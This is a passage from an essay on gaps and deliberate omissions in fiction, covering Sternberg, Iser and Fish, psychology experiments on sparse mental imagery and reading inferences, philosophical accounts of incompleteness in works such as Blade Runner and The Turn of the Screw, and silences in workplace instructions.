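Whether the text *conveyed* this depends on how strictly one takes the word. A speaker's accent conveys where he grew up, whether or not he wants it to, and the unnamed servants convey something in the same way. The second premise includes them because it requires only that the reader learn something from the omission. If it also required that the author meant the reader to notice, the premise would be narrower and harder to establish in any particular case.

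The same reasoning applies to Lady Macbeth's child. Shakespeare may have forgotten about it after the first act, but the audience would still have heard a woman speak of killing a baby that is never mentioned again, in a play full of murdered and imagined children. The omission's effect on them wouldn't depend on whether he planned it.

### Gaps and plot holes

Some omissions are mistakes, which readers often call plot holes. A *plot hole* is a place where the events of a story don't fit together, given the facts and rules the author has established. Readers can fill a gap in many ways, but they struggle to find even one answer that fits a plot hole. For example, if a burglar escapes through a door that the detective has just described as bricked up, every obvious explanation of the escape conflicts with that description.

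Fořt distinguishes missing information from contradictory information but says both cause gaps, since readers can't use a contradiction to build a single world. For the objection, it is better to keep the two separate. An editor who notices the bricked-up door and has the burglar use a window instead has corrected an error, and it would be strange to complain that he had destroyed part of the meaning. But if every unanswered question counted as a plot hole, the editor would have to "correct" the story of Gibeah as well. Reviewers can make this mistake, and so can the language models that researchers now test on finding plot holes.

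Some cases are hard to classify as either gaps or inconsistencies. Fořt describes how K., the hero of Kafka's *The Castle*, keeps walking round the village and returning to places that seem the same but have changed in the meantime. Kafka doesn't narrate the changes. They look like inconsistencies, but they are closer to gaps because a reader can suppose that something happened while K. was elsewhere.

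The Bible's story of David has an omission that is harder to interpret. David comes to King Saul's court as a musician, but in the next chapter he kills Goliath in front of Saul, who doesn't seem to recognize him. Scholars who study how biblical books were put together tend to explain such breaks as accidents of transmission or a writer's incompetence, and Sternberg complains that this dismisses omissions that matter. He believes this break is deliberate, because the two introductions give David both human approval in peacetime and God's approval in war. But David would have both kinds of approval even if an editor had joined two old stories without noticing the conflict, so they aren't evidence of a plan. It would help to find some sign elsewhere that the writer knew Saul should have recognized David.

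### Connections left to the reader

The German theorist Wolfgang Iser also used the term "blanks", but for almost the opposite of Sternberg's negligible omissions. Toker explains that Iser's *The Act of Reading* (published in English in 1978) treats a work of fiction as a series of instructions for imagining a situation. A blank is a place where the author hasn't indicated how one part of the series connects with another. The reader has to make the connection, and for Iser this is how communication starts.

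Toker takes up one of Iser's examples from *Tom Jones*. Fielding introduces Squire Allworthy as a perfect man and later shows him trusting the hypocrite Blifil, who deceives him completely. Fielding doesn't explain how a perfect man could be so deceived. A reader may first suppose that a perfect man cannot even conceive of someone pretending to be good. But Allworthy's trust has disastrous consequences, so the reader has to revise this view and accept that Allworthy's perfection evidently lacks discernment. The reader may then wonder why Fielding chose a perfect man to illustrate this failing, and conclude that a good disposition isn't enough without experience.

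By the end the reader knows what Blifil did and that Allworthy believed him, so no fact is missing here. According to Segal, the main difference between the two theorists is that Sternberg's gaps concern what happened in the world of the story and in what order, whereas Iser's term covers nearly anything the author leaves unsaid or unconnected.

Iser's blanks support the objection in a different way. A study guide that describes Allworthy as good but undiscerning hasn't invented anything, and Fielding probably implied as much. But a student who gets this conclusion from the guide misses the experience of first admiring Allworthy and then changing his mind, which the omission would have given him. The second premise doesn't quite cover this loss, because it is about the information readers get from omissions.

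### Whether readers create the gaps they find

The American critic Stanley Fish attacked Iser's theory in a 1981 essay, translated into Italian as *Chi ha paura di Wolfgang Iser?* (Fish, 2011). He thought the theory was popular because it offers something to everyone. It treats the text like a script and the reader like a performer, so readers contribute to the meaning while the text keeps them from being arbitrary. Fish denied that the work of making meaning can be divided between text and reader in this way. He argued that people have access to the world, and to texts, only through interpretation, so no script with spaces marked for the reader exists before interpretation. In his view, readers' assumptions produce both the spaces and what fills them.

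He used the example of Allworthy to argue against Iser. As Toker reports the argument, a reader may believe that a wholly good person cannot suspect evil. Such a reader sees no conflict between Allworthy's perfection and his gullibility, so for that reader there is no gap.

Even if most readers see a meaningful omission in a text, their agreement isn't enough to establish that it is there. Fish argues in *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?* that agreement among readers shows the power of an *interpretive community*, a group whose shared habits of reading lead its members to find the same things. It doesn't prove that the object they agree about is stable.

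Toker finds a better reply in Iser's own book. Iser had already treated the belief that perfection cannot suspect pretence as a stage that readers pass through. A reader who holds this belief will easily get past Allworthy's gullibility, but will then run into the harm Allworthy does by acting on that gullibility, both in private and as a magistrate. Toker also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Harrison, who preferred to speak of stumbling blocks. The blocks are there in the road, and readers differ only in whether they skip over them or trip.

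This reply addresses Fish's example better than it addresses his argument. He could say that the harm is a stumbling block only for readers who expect goodness to have good results, and that someone who expects the innocent to suffer in this world would read on without difficulty. Toker herself allows that it is another question whether the reader in Fish's example would finally be persuaded.

Fish seems right that nobody notices an omission without expecting something in its place. But this doesn't refute the second premise, because a signal can depend on convention. The words of *Tom Jones* also mean what they do by convention, and Fielding still tells his readers things with them. An author who knows what his readers expect can communicate by leaving it out. Conventions determine the accidental rates in the calculation above, so if novelists began leaving out the narrator's sex as casually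 as they leave out eye colour, readers would soon learn very little from the omission.

Fish's argument does require the premise to specify which readers it covers, because an omission may be informative to some readers and not to others. A reader who thinks that a good man can't suspect evil loses nothing when a study guide attributes Allworthy's mistake to innocence. But a classmate who had been wondering how such a man could be so badly fooled might stop wondering after reading that explanation.

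## Whether readers fill gaps at all

Iser and Fish disagreed about where gaps come from, but both assumed that readers fill them. If readers supplied every detail a text lacked, the objection's third premise, that gap-filling replaces an omission with a specific answer, would matter for every reader of every story. Psychologists have tested whether readers do this by asking people what they picture when they read a sentence and by timing them as they read. Their experiments suggest that readers work out what they need to follow a text and leave much else open, at least until someone asks them about it.

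### A ball of no particular colour

Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023), in *Non-commitment in mental imagery*, asked more than 1,800 people, over five studies, to imagine short everyday scenes. In the first study, participants had to picture this scene as vividly as they could: "a person walks into a room and knocks a ball off a table". They then marked whether each of nine properties, such as the colour of the ball, the shape of the table and the person's height, had been part of their mental image. According to Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*, 78% left out at least two of the nine. Ullman (2023), in *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, writes that most people left out two to four.

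The researchers call this *non-commitment*. Philosophers had long pointed out that someone can imagine a striped tiger without imagining a particular number of stripes. That isn't very surprising, because people can also look at a real tiger without knowing how many stripes it has. But anyone watching a real ball roll off a table would normally see its colour.

A second study used four other scenes, including one of a shopper putting a piece of fruit in a bag. Nearly everyone imagined the fruit at a particular size, but very few imagined a person's clothes, age or build. Whether people imagine gender seems to depend on the scene. Ullman lists it among the properties that few people imagined, whereas Discover's *Why Your Imagination May Be Leaving Out Crucial Details* reports that a strong majority pictured the gender of the person who knocks the ball off the table.

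Participants might have said "no" when they meant that the image was blurred or that they had forgotten it. The third study therefore let them answer "don't know", "don't remember" or "other", and only about 4% of answers were one of these. People with vivid imaginations left out properties too. In two further studies, how vividly people imagined a scene was only very weakly linked to how many properties they included. Ullman told Scientific American that some people call their image as vivid as real life and then say they "didn't bother" with the colour of the ball.

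Offering people a "no" option may encourage them to choose it, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But this wouldn't explain why they said "no" so much more often about clothes than about the size of a fruit.

### The effect of asking

In the last study, Bigelow and his colleagues removed the option to answer "no" and asked people to describe each property in their own words. In the earlier studies, about 80% had said that the person's clothes were not part of their image. This time 99% described the clothes, often in detail, although they were free to write that they hadn't thought about them. One participant reported a tight black shirt, light blue jeans ripped at the cuffs, and white shoes with a red streak along the sole.

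Ullman thinks people imagine a sparse scene and fill in details on request. He compares this to *confabulation*, in which someone makes up a memory or a reason for a decision without realizing it. He admits that the participants may have had a full image all along and described it accurately, but then it is hard to explain why most people in the earlier studies denied picturing any clothes. A third possibility is that participants imagined the scene again, this time with clothes, when they read the question. If they either confabulated or imagined the scene again, the question caused the filling.

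Asking readers about a gap in a story may prompt them to fill it. If a teacher asks her class what Lady Macbeth's child was like, she may get thirty different descriptions, some with names, even if none of her pupils had imagined the child while reading *Macbeth*. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, who was not involved in the studies, raised a similar concern about police interviews in which witnesses try to visualize a crime.

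The objection's fourth premise is that people who get a filled-in version can't tell what the author left open. The same may be true of people who read the original. If the participants confabulated the ripped jeans, a reader who imagines that Lady Macbeth had a son who died may be unable to tell afterwards that he made the son up. However, some participants may have known they were inventing clothes to please the experimenter, and the study can't show which ones did.

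In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cognitive scientist explains how we see what isn't real* (2026), a researcher compares imagination to lazy evaluation, a computing technique that delays a calculation until its result is needed. A person can think of 17 times 63 without working it out. Similarly, someone who imagines a strawberry may not picture it as red until someone asks about its colour, even though he knows strawberries are red.

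The comparison fits implicit truths better than gaps. The product of 17 and 63 is 1,071 whether or not anyone works it out, and readers can infer from general knowledge that the strawberry is red, but nothing determines the colour of the ball. A reader who gives a colour for both has inferred the strawberry's and invented the ball's, and may not notice the difference.

### Never formed, or formed and missed

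People also miss things in real scenes, even a gorilla on a basketball court, so perhaps they imagine the ball in full colour and then fail to notice or remember the colour. Ullman doubted this and proposed a test. If inattention explained both kinds of omission, people should tend to leave out of an imagined scene the same properties they miss when briefly shown a real picture of it. He offered to bet "three nickels" that there would be little or no correlation.

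A later preprint, *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, reports three experiments with 3,895 participants, including a test of this kind. The test showed no correlation between the two sets of properties. This counts against the idea that people form full mental pictures and miss parts of them as they would miss parts of a photograph. People might still forget details of an imagined scene in a way that has no parallel in looking at a picture.

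The other experiments examined the order in which people build a scene. People started with the main objects and their positions, then added physical properties, and finally colour and texture. The order stayed the same when the researchers interrupted them or constrained how they built the scene. This supports the view that the missing details were never there, because someone who stopped early would have placed a ball without giving it a colour.

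Many of the details people leave out of these scenes are what Sternberg would call blanks, such as a passer-by's hair or jeans. If the same is true of novels, the gaps readers leave unfilled are mostly those that would do the least harm if filled. Ryan's account of readers can also still hold, since someone can assume that a ball has a colour without imagining one.

### A cow in the road

Readers may supply a detail more quickly when the wording pushes them towards it. Arslan and Kominsky (2025), in *Blind spots in the mind's eye*, asked 38 people to spend at least a minute imagining a riddle. In the riddle, a brown cow is lying in a country road. The street lights are off, there is no moon, and the sky is cloudy. A truck approaches at full speed without headlights, yet the driver easily sees the cow from far away and avoids it. The answer is that it is daytime.

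On average, participants had imagined 54% of the nine features they were asked about, and nobody had imagined all nine. The driver's clothes were again the feature that the fewest participants had imagined. But 35 of the 38 had imagined a time of day, and 19 of them had imagined night. The riddle never mentions night, but its references to street lights and the moon suggest it, and these readers supplied it although it made the rest of the story hard to explain.

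Only eight people solved the riddle, and seven of them were among the ten who had pictured full daylight. People who imagined more features were no more likely to find the solution, so adding detail did not make the scene more coherent. People struggled because they had added one wrong detail without treating it as a guess. This is the best evidence in these studies that readers sometimes fill in a specific answer without being asked, though it comes from one riddle written to mislead them. The time of day also isn't strictly a gap, because the driver's clear view of the cow implies daylight.

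Arslan and Kominsky also tested whether readers fit the parts of a scene together. In a story of about 200 words, a man squints at the sun through one window while his cat, on the windowsill opposite, casts a long shadow across the floor. The sun would have to be on both sides of the house. Only two of 15 readers noticed, and only after the researchers told them the story contained an error. In a second group, two of 23 noticed. Poor memory doesn't explain this, since 18 of the 20 people in that experiment who made no mistakes on a memory test still missed the contradiction.

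Seven of 15 readers caught a blunter contradiction about where a couch and a window were, so the results depend partly on the wording. Even so, readers who had built a complete scene from the words should have noticed a second sun.

### What readers infer as they read

Readers can add to a text by picturing a scene, but they can also draw an inference, such as that Lady Macbeth has given birth, without picturing anything. In the 1990s psychologists disagreed about how many inferences people draw during ordinary reading.

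In 1992, Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed a minimal account, in which readers with no special purpose make only the inferences that connect neighbouring sentences and those that rest on easily available information. In *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994), Graesser, Singer and Trabasso proposed a *constructionist* account instead, in which readers search for meaning, trying to make the story coherent as a whole and to explain why things happen in it. But they agreed that readers make only some of the inferences they could.

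The minimal side's best-known example is a sentence in which an actress suddenly falls from the 14th storey while a film crew is preparing to shoot close-ups. In an experiment by McKoon and Ratcliff, participants read sentences like this and later decided whether a word such as "dead" had appeared in one of them. A reader who has inferred the death should find it harder to say that the word wasn't there. People aged 60 to 90 made such inferences to the same extent as college-age adults. But McKoon and Ratcliff describe the inference only as "something bad would happen", which leaves open whether she died.

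Inferences of this kind also seem to fade quickly. In *What is minimal about predictive inferences?*, McDaniel, Schmalhofer and Keefe (2001) describe the usual finding from experiments in which people read a sentence that makes some event very likely, then read a word aloud. As expected under the minimal account, people pronounce a word for that event faster if it appears immediately after the sentence, but not if another sentence comes in between.

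On the constructionist side, Long and Golding (1993), in *Superordinate Goal Inferences*, tested whether readers infer a character's overarching goal. If a boy in a story breaks open his money box before his mother's birthday, his overarching goal might be to buy her a present, and a subordinate goal might be to fetch a hammer. Long and Golding flashed stories in rapid succession and then, within a quarter of a second, a string of letters, which participants had to classify as a word or a non-word. Participants who understood the stories well recognized words for overarching goals faster than words for subordinate ones, which suggests that they had already inferred the overarching goal. Participants who understood the stories poorly showed no reliable difference. So some readers look for explanations very quickly, but the experiment doesn't support the same claim about all readers.

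Readers do not automatically make even the inferences needed to connect neighbouring sentences. In *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, Noordman, Vonk and colleagues review experiments with short factual texts, including one on spray cans which says that chlorine compounds make good propellants because they react with almost no other substance. To understand this explanation, a reader has to infer that a propellant must not react with the product in the can. If people make this inference as they read, they should read the sentence faster when the text has already stated the missing fact, but they were not significantly faster. When the researchers added a sentence stating the opposite of that fact, 76% of readers who were checking the text for improvements missed the conflict, and 45% missed it even after a warning that there might be one.

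The result changed when the researchers asked readers beforehand how spray cans work. Readers then took about 0.7 seconds longer over the sentence if the fact was missing, presumably because they were now working it out. Asking about a different part of the text had no such effect. In the last imagery study, too, people supplied what was missing when a question called for it.

Readers also made the inference without being asked a question if the subject was familiar. In another text, a girl looking for a room to rent finds a large one where she isn't allowed to make music. Readers inferred that this was a drawback for her, which implies that she plays an instrument, an implicit truth of the story. Which instrument she plays is a gap, and readers don't have to fill it to understand why she might turn down the room. Most of the inferences in this dispute are about implicit truths, so even the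 constructionist account gives little support to the idea that readers routinely fill gaps.

### From single sentences to *Macbeth*

Most of the scenes in the imagery studies are single sentences that nobody wrote to make readers wonder about the colour of a ball, whereas *Macbeth* gives its audience a reason to wonder about the child. A reader who spends a week with a novel also has far longer to picture its heroine than a participant has to picture a person walking into a room, and may give her a face the author never described. But unlike the participant, the reader has no instruction to imagine everything as vividly as possible, and may picture less.

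A reader can also leave an omission unfilled and still miss its significance. Someone who never thinks about Lady Macbeth's child hasn't made up the details Shakespeare left out, but he hasn't learned anything from their absence either. He might if a teacher asked him about the child and made it clear that "the play doesn't say" was an acceptable answer.

A similar experiment could test this on literature. Researchers could give two groups the scene with the nursing speech and ask what became of the child, letting only the first group answer that they hadn't thought about it. If most of the first group gave that answer while the second described the child dying or going into foster care, being asked would again be the most likely reason readers filled the gap. If most of the first group had already decided what happened to the child before being asked, the results for balls and supermarket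 fruit would be a poor guide to how people read Shakespeare.

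## Which gaps a reader may fill

Even if readers seldom fill gaps unless somebody asks, they may or may not be wrong to fill one. A reader who imagines that Sherlock Holmes's enemy Professor Moriarty has blue eyes hardly seems to have made a mistake, although Conan Doyle never gave their colour. It seems more like a mistake to finish an unsolved murder mystery and simply decide that the butler did it. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference by asking what readers of a story ought to imagine.

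### Prescribed imaginings

The idea that readers ought to imagine certain things comes from Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). Walton held that imagining, which people usually think of as free, can be correct or incorrect, just as beliefs can. A person who reads *The Lord of the Rings* without imagining any hobbits has got the book wrong, much as a person who believes a falsehood has got the world wrong. In Walton's terms, a story *prescribes* whatever readers ought to imagine if they want to appreciate it as fiction. This requirement doesn't apply to someone reading only for another purpose, such as counting Tolkien's pronouns. Walton originally defined truth in a story as whatever the story prescribes, but later decided that this definition was too broad.

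This covers what is true in the story, but Williams and Woodward (2021) point out in *The Cognitive Role of Fictionality* that it leaves open what to do where neither a claim nor its denial is true. Readers aren't required to imagine that Moriarty's eyes are blue, or that they aren't. But not being required to imagine something doesn't mean being forbidden to, just as a host who doesn't require his guests to dance hasn't forbidden them to. A reader might be free to imagine either, or might have to imagine neither.

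Williams and Woodward think that readers may fill some gaps but should leave others open. Readers may settle unimportant details as they like, such as those about Moriarty's eyes or Watson's first word. Williams and Woodward's example of a gap to leave open comes from Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), in which Rick Deckard hunts *replicants*, artificial people who are very hard to tell from human beings. The film raises the possibility that Deckard is a replicant himself. They believe that the evidence is deliberately balanced, and that viewers who jump to either conclusion miss the point because they should wonder about Deckard without deciding.

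They also forbid answers to what Walton called *silly questions*, such as how Othello, a soldier, can improvise such fine verse, or why nobody in the cartoon *South Park* notices that Kenny, who dies in one episode, is back in the next. Williams and Woodward doubt that we can get rid of the problem by saying that Othello doesn't really speak verse in the world of the play. Even if the pig in the film *Babe* doesn't really speak English, he clearly communicates with the other animals somehow, and it would be just as silly to ask how. The right response to a silly question also differs from the right response to Deckard, because the audience isn't supposed to wonder about a silly question at all.

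### Authorized games

Walton's theory accounts for this difference. He compared reading to children's games of make-believe. If the children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump in the bushes is a bear in their game, even if no one has seen it yet. A reader plays a similar game with a book, using its sentences instead of stumps, and some games suit the book better than others. A reader of *The Lord of the Rings* could play a game in which the hero, Frodo, is secretly working for his enemy Sauron, but in Walton's terms this game isn't *authorized* for the book.

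On this view, something is true in a story if it is true in every authorized game. A gap can arise in two ways. In *permissive incompleteness*, authorized games differ. Moriarty has blue eyes in one authorized game and brown eyes in another, so neither colour is true in the story, and a reader may play either game. In *prohibitive incompleteness*, no authorized game settles the matter. No authorized game for *Blade Runner* makes Deckard a replicant and none makes him human, so a viewer who decides either way is playing an unauthorized game.

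Lewis's analysis has the same structure but uses possible worlds instead of games of make-believe. Because possible worlds, unlike games, are always complete, his analysis can't distinguish between the gaps about Deckard and Moriarty.

Prohibitive gaps differ from informative omissions. Shakespeare's failure to explain Othello's verse tells the audience hardly anything about Othello, yet an explanation would be out of place. Conversely, a reader of the 1850s novel with the unnamed servants may imagine that the footman is called Thomas and still learn something from the omission. Readers of an adaptation that named him could not, because the omission would be gone.

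In *Interactivity, Fictionality, and Incompleteness*, Wildman and Woodward (2018) add a kind of gap that the audience has to fill. At the end of the video game *Dark Souls*, the player must either rekindle a dying fire or let the world go dark. The designers favour neither ending, but a player who switches the machine off to avoid choosing has stopped engaging with the work. Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni reply that this isn't incompleteness, since anyone who plays to the end settles the question and has the authority to do so. A theatre company must likewise cast a Lady Macbeth of some particular age, but nobody would take its choice as settling how old she is in Shakespeare's play.

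The appeal to games does not explain which additions are authorized. Williams (2011), in the draft *Incomplete fictions and Imagination*, asked what rule could make Watson's eyes blue in one authorized game and brown in another, when no sentence in the stories implies either. If readers could add whatever they liked, they could also make the butler the culprit, so a defender of this view must explain why they may choose an eye colour but not a culprit. The later paper leaves this to further study of how people make and use fiction. Without such a rule, "authorized" mostly records a judgement that readers have already made about each case.

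### Why truth is the wrong comparison

Williams and Woodward accept the two kinds of incompleteness, but they conclude that we must reject Walton's comparison between fiction and truth. On that comparison, imagining is related to what is true in a story as belief is related to what is true. A gap in a story would then be like a claim that is neither true nor false. Since nobody should believe such a claim, the comparison implies that nobody should imagine an answer to any gap, even one about Moriarty's eyes.

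A follower of Walton can escape this by applying the comparison only within a game. Once a reader begins a game in which Moriarty's eyes are blue, it is true in that game that they are blue, and the reader should imagine them that way. But this doesn't help with Deckard, because a viewer ought to be uncertain about him. Uncertainty is as wrong as belief when a claim is neither true nor false, like a claim about the present king of France.

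Williams and Woodward therefore compare fiction with evidence. Someone who has only a gut feeling that Berlin is the capital of Germany is right, but if he is completely sure of it he is more confident than his evidence allows. They suggest that imagining also comes in degrees, and that a reader's *imaginative confidence* in a claim should equal the probability of that claim given the story's evidence:

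*c*(*p*) = P(*p* | *E*)

Here *c*(*p*) is the reader's imaginative confidence in the claim *p*, and *E* is the evidence. If *E* is everything true in the story, then claims that are true in the story get a confidence of 1, claims that are false in it get 0, and claims about gaps fall in between.

A viewer of *Blade Runner* can be quite sure that the film doesn't settle whether Deckard is a replicant, so he isn't uncertain about the film. He also doesn't imagine a world in which the matter is left to chance, since in that world Deckard either was manufactured or wasn't. The remaining uncertainty belongs to the imagining itself, which is why it needs a special kind of confidence. The viewers of *JAG* who wondered about Bud's coin are in the same position.

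Two invented films show what the formula adds to the distinction between permissive and prohibitive gaps. Both end with a villain rolling a die that will kill the hero if it comes up six, and the screen goes dark before the die stops. In *Fair* the die is fair, and in *Bias* the villain has weighted it to land on six half the time. The hero's fate is a gap in both, but the audience should give his death a probability of one sixth in the first and one half in the second. Classifying the gaps as permissive or prohibitive would not capture this difference.

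### The spinning top

Williams and Woodward use Christopher Nolan's film *Inception* to ask what counts as the story's evidence. Its hero, Dom Cobb, enters other people's dreams and spins a top to check whether he is awake. The top eventually falls over if he is awake but spins forever if he is dreaming. In the last scene he sets it spinning, and the screen goes dark while it is still spinning.

Two viewers, Charlotte and Lukas, know how the top works. Charlotte leaves as soon as the screen goes dark, but Lukas stays for the credits and hears the top fall. Assuming this sound makes it true in the film that Cobb is awake, Lukas should imagine this with full confidence.

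How confidently Charlotte should imagine that Cobb is awake depends on what counts as evidence. If the evidence is everything true in the film, she too should be fully confident, even though she can't know about the sound. If it is only what she knows to be true in the film, her confidence should be somewhere in the middle. Williams and Woodward find the second definition more natural. Under the first, Charlotte should be unsure whether Cobb is awake in the film, yet imagine with full confidence that he is.

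They admit that Nolan has called the sound part of the score and denied that it means the top fell. If Nolan is right, Lukas is the one who made the mistake, because he took music for evidence. Suppose Lukas then tells Charlotte on the way home that Cobb was awake. She has good reason to believe a friend who stayed to the end, so she would imagine the ending as confidently as he does, without learning that the film leaves it open. The objection's fourth premise describes this situation.

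### Blue eyes again

If confidence has to match the evidence, it isn't clear why a reader may imagine Moriarty with blue eyes. Suppose the stories make blue eyes 30% likely. A reader who flatly imagines them as blue is then too confident, like a viewer who decides that Deckard is a replicant. Williams and Woodward call this the *permission problem* and offer two solutions.

One reply is to let readers add to the evidence. A reader could make it a rule of his own game that Moriarty's eyes are whatever colour he pictures, and his confidence would then match the evidence of that game. But a viewer of *Blade Runner* could adopt a similar rule about Deckard. To prevent that, the reply again needs the list of authorized games, which has the weakness Williams found.

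One could also say that the reader only *supposes* that Moriarty's eyes are blue. People often suppose things without believing them, for instance to work out what would follow. Williams's draft has a good argument for this. If a reader who had pictured Watson with blue eyes learned that a murderer had killed every blue-eyed guest at Watson's inn, he would just change the colour he imagined rather than despair for Watson. Readers of true stories do the same. Someone who pictures a real detective with blue eyes while reading about his cases will say, if challenged, that he had no idea what colour they were.

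This seems the better reply, and it fits the experiments in which people supplied clothes and colours only when a researcher asked about them. It also distinguishes between a spectator who supposes for an evening that Lady Macbeth's child was a boy who died and the writer who told schoolchildren this as part of the story.

But if supposing is harmless, a viewer may suppose that Deckard is a replicant too. Williams and Woodward agree, and think that speculating about an open question sometimes requires it. Deckard and Moriarty then differ much less than they first appeared to. Still, a reader can keep a blue-eyed Moriarty through all the stories and lose nothing, whereas a viewer who supposed that Deckard was a replicant and never tried the alternative would miss a good deal of the film. Williams and Woodward's formula doesn't explain this difference, since it treats both suppositions as claims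 with middling probabilities.

The formula handles silly questions less well. There is presumably some probability that Othello took lessons in rhetoric, and the formula requires a reader to be that confident that he did, but Walton's point was that the reader shouldn't be considering the question.

### Ghosts at Bly

Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* is a harder test, because the story gives readers strong reasons for two incompatible answers. A young governess takes charge of two children, Miles and Flora, at a lonely country house. She comes to believe that she is seeing the ghosts of two dead servants and that they are corrupting the children. In the last scene she forces Miles to face one of them, and he dies in her arms. Readers have argued ever since about whether she saw ghosts or imagined them.

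*Sensing Ambiguity in Henry James' "The Turn of the Screw"* (Makarenkov and Segalovitz, 2020) collects the evidence for and against the ghosts being real. The governess describes a man she has never heard of so exactly that the housekeeper recognizes him as the dead valet. She later became a respected governess elsewhere, which is unlikely for a woman who hallucinates. But she is the only person who certainly sees the ghosts. The children deny seeing them, and the housekeeper looks where the governess points and finds nothing. The governess has also hardly slept since she arrived at Bly, and she is infatuated with her employer.

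James published the story in 1898. According to Makarenkov and Segalovitz, critics began seriously disputing whether the ghosts were real around 1920, and they argued for one side or the other through the middle of the century. From the 1980s, most came to think that James had built the story to support both readings. The critic Brad Leithauser writes that attempts to solve the book "unwittingly work toward its diminution", which is the objection to gap-filling applied to a single work. The story is ambiguous as well as incomplete, so a critic who decides that the governess is mad rules out a reading that James supported.

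Makarenkov and Segalovitz tried to measure the balance with a technique older than today's large language models. They represented each word by a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in James's other works, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Then they compared the story's words with a list about ghosts and a list about insanity. When a literary scholar chose the words on both lists from the story itself, the average similarity was 0.198 for ghosts and 0.205 for insanity. The two figures also rose and fell together from chapter to chapter.

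This is weaker evidence of ambiguity than it looks. The nearly equal figures come from one of several combinations of word lists and source texts that they tried. When they took both the lists and the numbers from modern sources such as Wikipedia, insanity scored 0.081 in one comparison and ghosts only 0.045. They attribute such differences to changes in English since James's day. That is possible, but they also judged each combination by how even its results were. Besides, any frightening story has words like "apparition" and "nervous" in the same chapters, even if its ghosts are plainly real. Running the same test on a ghost story that nobody finds ambiguous would have helped.

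Suppose, though, that James did balance the story perfectly, so that each detail is exactly as likely if the ghosts are real as if the governess imagines them. A reader should then finish with the same confidence in each reading that he started with. If he starts from real life and gives ghosts one chance in a million, he should finish almost certain that the governess is deluded. If he starts from other tales told round the fire at Christmas, which is how James introduces this one, he might begin 95% confident that the ghosts are real and stay there. He should finish equally confident in both readings only if he began that way, and the story's balance gives him no reason to.

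In Williams's draft, readers start from the same probabilities they would use for real evidence, which here would overwhelmingly favour madness. Starting instead with an even chance that the book is a ghost story gives the expected answer, but only by assuming the uncertainty about genre that critics were trying to explain.

A confidence of one half also seems inadequate to describe what readers get from James. Readers should have the same confidence about how Bud's coin lands, yet the end of *JAG* affects them very differently from *The Turn of the Screw*. Williams and Woodward could fairly answer that a reader has many connected degrees of confidence, and that the two works differ in these connections. Whether the ghosts are real affects nearly everything else in James's story, whereas Bud's coin decides only who resigns. If the ghosts are real, the governess is brave and the children are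 probably lying. If they aren't, she may have frightened an innocent boy to death.

This answer mostly succeeds, but it makes the even split less important. A reader who ends up 80% sure that the ghosts are real can still follow both accounts through every scene and appreciate the case for each. Another reader might arrive at exactly 50% because he stopped paying attention. For reading the story well, the first reader's effort to keep both accounts going seems to matter much more than his final number.

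The philosophers disagree about which kind of gap this is. Williams calls it permissive in a draft, because a reader may take the book either way. Williams and Woodward leave the question open. Wildman and Woodward lean towards calling it prohibitive, like the question about Deckard, and point out that a reader can imagine the story without settling on either reading. They also mention that there may be no gap if James meant to write only a ghost story and his intention counts.

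### Who decides

The people who made *Blade Runner* disagree about whether Deckard is a replicant, so asking them doesn't settle how to fill that gap. The British Film Institute's *Blade Runner* (2015), a history of the film, reports that Ridley Scott, the director, has long believed Deckard to be a replicant. Harrison Ford, who played him, thought the audience "deserved one human being on screen". CinemaBlend's *Blade Runner's Harrison Ford Weighs In On Long-Standing Deckard Replicant Debate* reports that Hampton Fancher, one of the screenwriters, has said he didn't write Deckard as a replicant.

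Ford has not been consistent either. The journalist Ryan Britt reported that, shortly before the sequel came out in 2017, Ford wanted the question to remain a mystery. In a later interview quoted by Inverse, Ford said, "I always knew that I was a replicant", and explained that a replicant would want to believe he was human.

Scott says what Deckard is, whereas Ford, when he asked for a mystery, was saying what kind of gap the film should have. Ford could have been right about that whatever he privately thought about Deckard.

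Williams and Woodward don't think that the makers' beliefs settle the matter. They also appeal to charity, the principle that one should prefer an interpretation that makes the work better, and they think *Blade Runner* is better if it leaves Deckard's nature open. Many viewers would agree, but someone who finds the film more moving if Deckard is a replicant could use the same principle to reach Scott's answer. Elsewhere, Williams and Woodward are more trusting of a maker's word, citing without objection J. K. Rowling's statement that the first Harry Potter book leaves the colour of Hermione's skin open.

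The version of *Blade Runner* also matters. The producers took control of the film from Scott, and after bad test screenings they cut a dream about a unicorn, which hints that somebody implanted Deckard's memories. Scott later restored his own version, and the BFI counts seven edits. On the evidence view, audiences in 1982 should have been less confident that Deckard was a replicant than people who see Scott's final cut. The question might even be settled in one version but not in another.

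Makers who agree that a gap should stay open can still fail to make this clear to their audience. Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni describe an expansion of the video game *Outer Wilds* that ends with pictures of the player's character sailing towards the horizon with someone who has since disappeared. The designers meant this as a poetic, ambiguous ending, but many players took it for a clue and went looking for the missing character. Their search was reasonable, since in most games players are meant to find a missing person. The designers later wondered whether they had made a mistake.

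Shakespeare left no interviews about *Macbeth*, so a reader has only the play and its conventions to go on. No character in the play wonders about the child, so an answer about the child is less clearly out of place than one about Deckard.

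## What silence in an instruction can mean

A director asks her assistant to draft a letter telling clients that the office will move to Bridge Street. She doesn't mention the order of the paragraphs, the typeface or the date of the move. Each of these omissions is a *silence*, meaning the instruction doesn't address something that affects how to carry it out. The letter must have some paragraph order and typeface, and the clients will want to know the date.

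The director didn't specify the order because she trusts the assistant to choose a good one, so the order is a matter of *discretion*. If he puts the new address after a page on the firm's history, she can fairly complain, although he hasn't disobeyed her. The typeface is a matter of *irrelevance*. She doesn't care which ordinary typeface he uses and would be irritated if he asked.

She gave no date because there isn't one. The landlord hasn't signed the lease, and she doesn't want clients to think the firm has settled on a day. This kind of omission is *deliberate openness*. The assistant has to avoid "this spring" and "your next appointment will be at Bridge Street" as well as "on 1 March", because a client could infer from any of them that the timing had been decided.

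The objection to gap-filling applies to only one of these silences, the missing date. An assistant who picks Garamond removes nothing that the director wanted the letter to convey. But if the letter had no date, clients might have noticed and concluded that the plans were still loose. If the assistant writes "1 March", they believe a date that he made up, and they can't tell from the letter that he did.

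### Defaults, oversights and exclusions

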